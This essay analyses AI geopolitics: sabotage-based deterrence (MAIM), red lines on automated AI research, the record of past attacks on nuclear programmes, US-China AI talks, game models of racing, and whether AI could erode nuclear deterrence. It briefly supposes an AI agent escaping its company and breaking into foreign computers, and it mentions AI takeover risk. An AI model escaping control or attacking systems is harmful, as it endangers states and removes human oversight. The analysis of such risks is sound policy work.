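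Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if forbidden projects are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has started one. Analysts raise the alarm in 90% of the years when there is such a project and in 10% of the years when there isn't. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two alarms in three would be false. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm was real would rise to 81%. Inspectors inside the data centre could be that second source, but another agency studying the same photographs would not be independent, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

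Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger, like others, on the AI race rather than on MAIM. They also propose inspections, which the calculation supports. But until inspections begin, a government that has promised to act on its intelligence will sometimes respond to a false alarm.

### A line that companies approach by degrees

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the criticism that MAIM has no red lines. They say the activity to deter is fully automated AI research, and that disruption would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own.

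Companies are gradually getting closer to this. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

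Both companies were reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. These figures describe partly automated research, but they don't suggest an obvious point at which it would become fully automated.

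A government could say that a company crosses the line when AI leads most of its research, when staff stop reviewing individual experiments, or only when an AI system trains its successor with no human involvement. A company could avoid crossing the line under the last definition by paying someone to approve each experiment without reading it.

The choice matters because most of the acceleration could come at the very end. Suppose AI does a share f of the research in almost no time and the staff do the rest at their usual pace. The research then takes 1 − f times as long as before, so it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

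| Share of the research that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These are upper limits, because AI's share of the work takes time and experiments have to wait for chips even if few people are involved. But the pattern explains why a red line is hard to place. A line at 50% would forbid a fairly modest acceleration, while a line at 99% might leave little time to respond. An outsider could hardly distinguish 90% from 99%, because the data centre would look the same and use about as much electricity.

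### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The law also uses imprecise words such as "reasonable" and still influences how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, and they want governments to keep talking so that each learns how the others would respond to particular developments.

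Iran's behaviour after 2012 is some evidence for their view. That September, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a picture of a bomb at the United Nations. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make a bomb quickly. Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of the material to another form, but it continued to install centrifuges. The precise line seems to have limited Iran's stockpile, but it also made clear how much Iran could do without crossing it.

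The comparison with the power grid is less convincing. Everyone would recognise a national blackout as a single event, whereas a company can automate its research by a few percentage points a month, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Courts decide what is reasonable after hearing both sides, and people can study past rulings before they act, but no court would hear from both countries before one sabotaged the other's data centre.

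A vague threat also works best on people who want to stay well away from anything that might trigger it. A company that is afraid of its competitors will want to automate as much as it can, and may assume that an undefined threat does not apply to it.

### Days, months or years

Abecassis, of MIRI, worries that fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, this would take months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. They say that if it proves faster, states could agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin.

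Nobody has observed what either side is forecasting. Current practice gives some support to the slower forecast, because training a large model takes weeks or months and an automated researcher would have to wait for the result. But the automated researcher might find improvements that do not require training a large model from scratch.

Even if the process takes months, a rival has only the time left after it notices, checks the evidence and decides what to do. Past attacks on reactors suggest how long those steps take. Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001. Israel obtained photographs from inside it in early 2007 and bombed it about six months later, in September. Israel's cabinet approved an attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in October 1980, and the air force carried it out in June 1981.

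Governments that moved at this pace could stop a process that took a year or more if they noticed it early, but they would be too late to stop one that took three months. They could act faster by preparing beforehand and skipping the second check, but if two in three alarms are false, most of the resulting attacks would be mistakes.

An earlier red line would give rivals more time, but it would also forbid more of the work companies already do, which would weaken the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

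### What earlier attacks achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest thing to a record of what preventive sabotage can do, and the record is mixed.

The best-known case is Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on June 7, 1981, before it had begun operating. Iraq went on trying to build a bomb for another ten years, although the 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear governance says that Israeli air strikes destroyed its programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to use a slower, more difficult method, yet within a decade it was close to success. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

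Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians before the attack to 7,000 after it. He later made false claims about Iraq's weapons, so his figures may be unreliable, but the programme certainly grew. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is possible, although Braut-Hegghammer found the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium.

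Syria is a better example of success, since it is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. According to American intelligence, Syria built the reactor with North Korean help, which would have made it hard to replace. The civil war that began four years after the reactor was destroyed may also have stopped Syria from trying again.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran vary widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka studied inspectors' data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and found that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the attack. She argued that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that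 Iran could then fix.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States then struck three of them, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. In an early assessment that news organisations obtained, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

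Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to bomb grade. That September, analysts reported that satellite images showed Iran still digging at a deeper site near Natanz. The attack had damaged the programme but also made what remained harder to observe. If an attack on an AI project had the same effect, the attacker would know less about the project when deciding whether to strike again.

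A delay could matter more to an AI project than it did to the Iranian or Iraqi nuclear programs. If the gap between the best American and Chinese models is about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, a country delayed by a year could lose its lead. But a developer with a saved copy of its model may recover faster than Iran, which needed new centrifuges.

None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons at the time. A government that sees a project in time and is able to damage it may still decide not to attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers, who already knew about the test site, decided against an unprovoked attack. China exploded its bomb the following month.

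### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that rivals discuss their red lines before a crisis. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, but their announcements concern accidents and misuse more than limits on research.

Earlier talks between the United States and China went badly. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in further talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

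On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". According to The Standard's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said the two sides would next discuss which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or attacks by criminals and other non-state groups. President Trump and President Xi Jinping confirmed the arrangement at their summit that week. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general and does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence. The announcement by Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

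The incident line may be little more than a way for two officials to call each other. Four people familiar with the plan described it that way to Politico, according to *川習會前美拋AI通報機制*, a Taiwanese summary by 聯合新聞網. One said it was basically Scott Bessent and He Lifeng rather than a formal body of experts. The first dialogue also took place within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

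A working system would need more than this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results in September may be close to the most the relationship can support.

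In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. At the summit, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

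The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments complied fully, the agreement would not limit automated AI research.

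聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. The public achievements so far are a dialogue, an incident line without published procedures, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, Bessent could still use the line to tell He that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But this would work only if both sides answered the phone and China believed him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

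### Has any government endorsed sabotage?

No government has publicly adopted the sabotage of rival AI projects as its policy, and none appears to have specifically renounced it. The nearest thing to a rejection came in 2015, when a United Nations group of experts that included the United States, China and Russia agreed on voluntary rules for cyberspace, including one that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure by cyberattack. Each state decides what counts as critical, so a government could include its AI data centres, but the rule has no means of enforcement.

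American policy in late 2026 was to stay ahead of China. Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Such controls slow a rival's AI work openly and without damaging anything.

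Intelligence agencies could be preparing to sabotage a rival's AI even without a public policy of doing so. Neither the United States nor Israel, for example, has officially acknowledged creating Stuxnet. But secret preparations will deter a rival only if the rival suspects them.

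## Does the shared danger of AI, or the existing nuclear arsenal, restrain rivals by itself?

Sabotage restrains a rival only if some government prepares it and is willing to carry it out. Two other restraints might work without any new threat. If uncontrolled AI would ruin every country, including the one that built it, governments might hold back out of self-interest. And if one country pulled ahead in AI, the nuclear weapons its rivals already have might keep it from dominating them.

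### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence powerful enough to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race expect, would be as dangerous to that owner as to its rivals if it escaped control. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, but sudden progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Rivals might also go to war to stop the system from being built. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have so much power that the United States could lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

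Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country does best to hold back if the other does too, but would rather race than be the only one holding back, so restraint can last if each can check that the other is holding back.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by adjusting the prisoner's dilemma. In the starting version, each country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper cuts the payoff when both race to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Better technical control of AI would address only one of these, a takeover by the AI itself. It would not stop a preventive war or keep a small group from using an obedient system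 to seize power. The paper also cuts the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead might be too small to bring dominance and rivals could steal the winning model.

After these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Advocates of racing usually have in mind a rival that will race whatever happens. The paper takes no position on how to respond to such a rival because it considers one unrealistic.

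### If the rival races regardless

Suppose a country values winning the race at D, losing it at −D, and a catastrophe at −C. If the country joins the race, it has an even chance of winning. The probability of a catastrophe is p1 if it holds back and p2 if it joins.

A country that holds back either suffers the catastrophe or loses the race, so its expected payoff is

−p1C − (1 − p1)D

If it joins, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the catastrophe:

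−p2C

Joining therefore pays when

(p2 − p1)C < (1 − p1)D

If D is 100, C is 1,000 and p1 is 10%, the right-hand side is 90, so holding back is better only if joining adds more than 9 percentage points of risk. Suppose joining would raise the risk from 10% to 15%. The country then expects to lose 150 by joining and 190 by holding back, so it joins, even though a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as defeat.

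Only the added risk counts, because the country faces the original 10% either way. The choice also depends on how the government ranks the outcomes. If it thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, so that C equals D, joining would have to add 90 percentage points of risk before restraint became the better choice. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that fears both outcomes equally. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it builds.

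Two governments with the same values can also choose differently because they estimate the risk differently. One may trust its engineers and think that joining the race adds 3 percentage points of risk, while the other thinks it adds 15. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These surveys don't settle the disagreement, because they estimate the total risk and not how much one more racer adds to it.

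Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a government considering a nuclear attack knows that attacking would bring retaliation and that it can avoid this by not attacking. In the model, attacking adds close to 100 points of risk, far above any plausible threshold, and governments can recognize this danger without agreeing on a theory of AI.

The model favours restraint least when the rival will race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* argues that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, because it has less to fear. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival would stop too, in which case both would be safe and no worse off. The expected loss from holding back then falls from 190 to 133, and restraint is the better choice if joining the race adds more than about 3 points of risk. If the chance is 50%, restraint is better even if joining adds no risk.

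Whether China would reciprocate is therefore as important as how dangerous AI is. *Against racing to AGI* argued that the United States and China were not yet in a full race, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were free to download. Critics of a moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to American restraint, which Washington hasn't tried.

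### Prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt?

In his September 2026 column, Kluth bases his case for Chicken on Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where the main danger is an accident. He thinks autonomous AI agents add to that danger, as if the matches could light themselves.

The games differ in how a player should respond to a rival that races. The best response is to race too in the prisoner's dilemma, but to hold back in Chicken. In Stag Hunt, another name for the trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each should settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to. The model can produce all three games, with D and C as before, if mutual restraint is worth zero and carries no risk.

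| Risk if one country races | Risk if both race | Best answer to restraint | Best answer to racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| 10% | 15% | Hold back | Race | Stag Hunt |
| 10% | 25% | Hold back | Hold back | None, since restraint is always better |

These games differ by a few percentage points of risk, and nobody can estimate the risks that precisely. The United States and China may even believe they are playing different games.

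Kluth is right about Chicken if a second racer adds a lot of danger. But in Chicken, a government has a reason to vow that it will race whatever happens, so its rival cannot easily tell whether the vow is sincere.

Kluth would prefer the two countries to play Stag Hunt, with the benefits of AI as the stag. They cannot simply choose that game, because it depends on what each expects to gain or lose. In the table, Chicken becomes Stag Hunt when the danger of racing alone rises from 5% to 10% and a second racer adds less danger. Evidence that even a lone, careful developer would struggle to control superintelligence could therefore make it easier for them to agree on restraint. A promise to share the winner's gains could also help.

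Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model in which pausing only slows a country down, so it may still win. A country with a long lead might pause while the country behind races to overtake it. In this model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level. A pause becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

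They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite, among other evidence, a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But someone can want proof of safety and still object to losing a race to China, and governments may care more about losing than voters do.

### What could nuclear weapons still prevent?

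How badly losing the AI race would hurt a country depends partly on whether it could still defend itself. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later discussed it on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They argue that as long as a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, even a far more advanced rival cannot dictate to it on matters it considers vital. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over what Russia does. It has also had little success coercing North Korea, which is far poorer.

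A country that led in AI could still overtake its rivals in trade, science and espionage, since nobody would start a nuclear war over lost exports. Nor would nuclear weapons deter an AI that had escaped human control. But a surviving arsenal reduces both the harm of losing the race and the value of winning it. If it halves D in the model from 100 to 50, restraint becomes the better choice once joining the race adds 4.5 points of risk instead of 9. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that if nuclear deterrence still works against a country with superintelligence, that country's advantage isn't decisive and the main argument for racing fails.

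*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), warns that nuclear deterrence might fail because superintelligence might let its owner disarm a rival. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with that of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, which would help a country hide its weapons.

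### Could AI find submarines and mobile launchers?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead might be able to disarm its rivals by the mid-2030s. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale adds that lasers on satellites could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Following submarines continuously would require underwater drones.

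Winter-Levy is more doubtful that AI will make submarines easy to find, largely because of physics. Seawater blocks radar, so submarine hunters rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but those sensors would have to be spread over tens of millions of square miles. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long. A defending country could attack drones in its own waters, or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines.

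Mobile missile launchers are easier to find because satellites can see roads. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But a country can counter this cheaply, and without equally advanced AI, by putting netting over its roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all ten would be

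0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a 40% chance of missing at least one submarine would be an extraordinary gamble. Under long-standing American policy, destroying most of an enemy's weapons is still worthwhile, because losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. That may be a reason to strike if war already seems certain, but it is a poor reason to start a war otherwise.

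All the submarines could fail to retaliate, though, if an AI system found a flaw in the network that carries launch orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to judge. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even cutting off orders might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for their commanders if an attack destroys the country.

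### Could AI make missile defence work?

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could help with each of these steps and might make interceptors cheaper, but attackers can often add decoys for much less than it costs to add interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

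Pimpale thinks AI could change these economics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. He suggests the interceptor might cost only $100,000 if AI did most of the design and paperwork.

That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender may need several interceptors for each warhead.

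Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies. Production accounts for 31% to 51% of their spending, and that spending would remain even if AI made the rest, research and administration, free. Cutting total costs to a tenth would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. He expects production costs to fall somewhat, because production includes office work and the price of many components reflects design and testing more than materials. But factories, fuel and launches would still cost money.

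### Fast software, slow hardware

The time needed to build hardware protects nuclear deterrence about as much as physics does. Satellites, drones and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can watch them appear. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of its new radar network in 2028. A country behind in AI would have time to add decoys, warheads or submarines, though he warns that each addition might cost more than its rival's countermeasure.

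Software could change the balance much faster. According to Winter-Levy, a country that suddenly became better at analysing the intelligence it already collects might locate many more launchers without its rivals noticing. If AI improved very quickly, those rivals could be vulnerable until they adapted. But a president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on an untested system to have found every target. The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

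The Modern War Institute expects any AI lead to be brief and hard to judge at the time. Doubt about who is ahead could make an attacker more cautious, but it could also push both sides to build more weapons. Research does not yet show which effect is more likely. According to a RAND report described in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change war.

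Fear could weaken deterrence even if the submarines remain hidden. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country may keep its weapons closer to immediate launch if it merely believes its rival can find them. Winter-Levy adds that a government worried about its communications might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would make its weapons harder to disable but an accidental nuclear war more likely.
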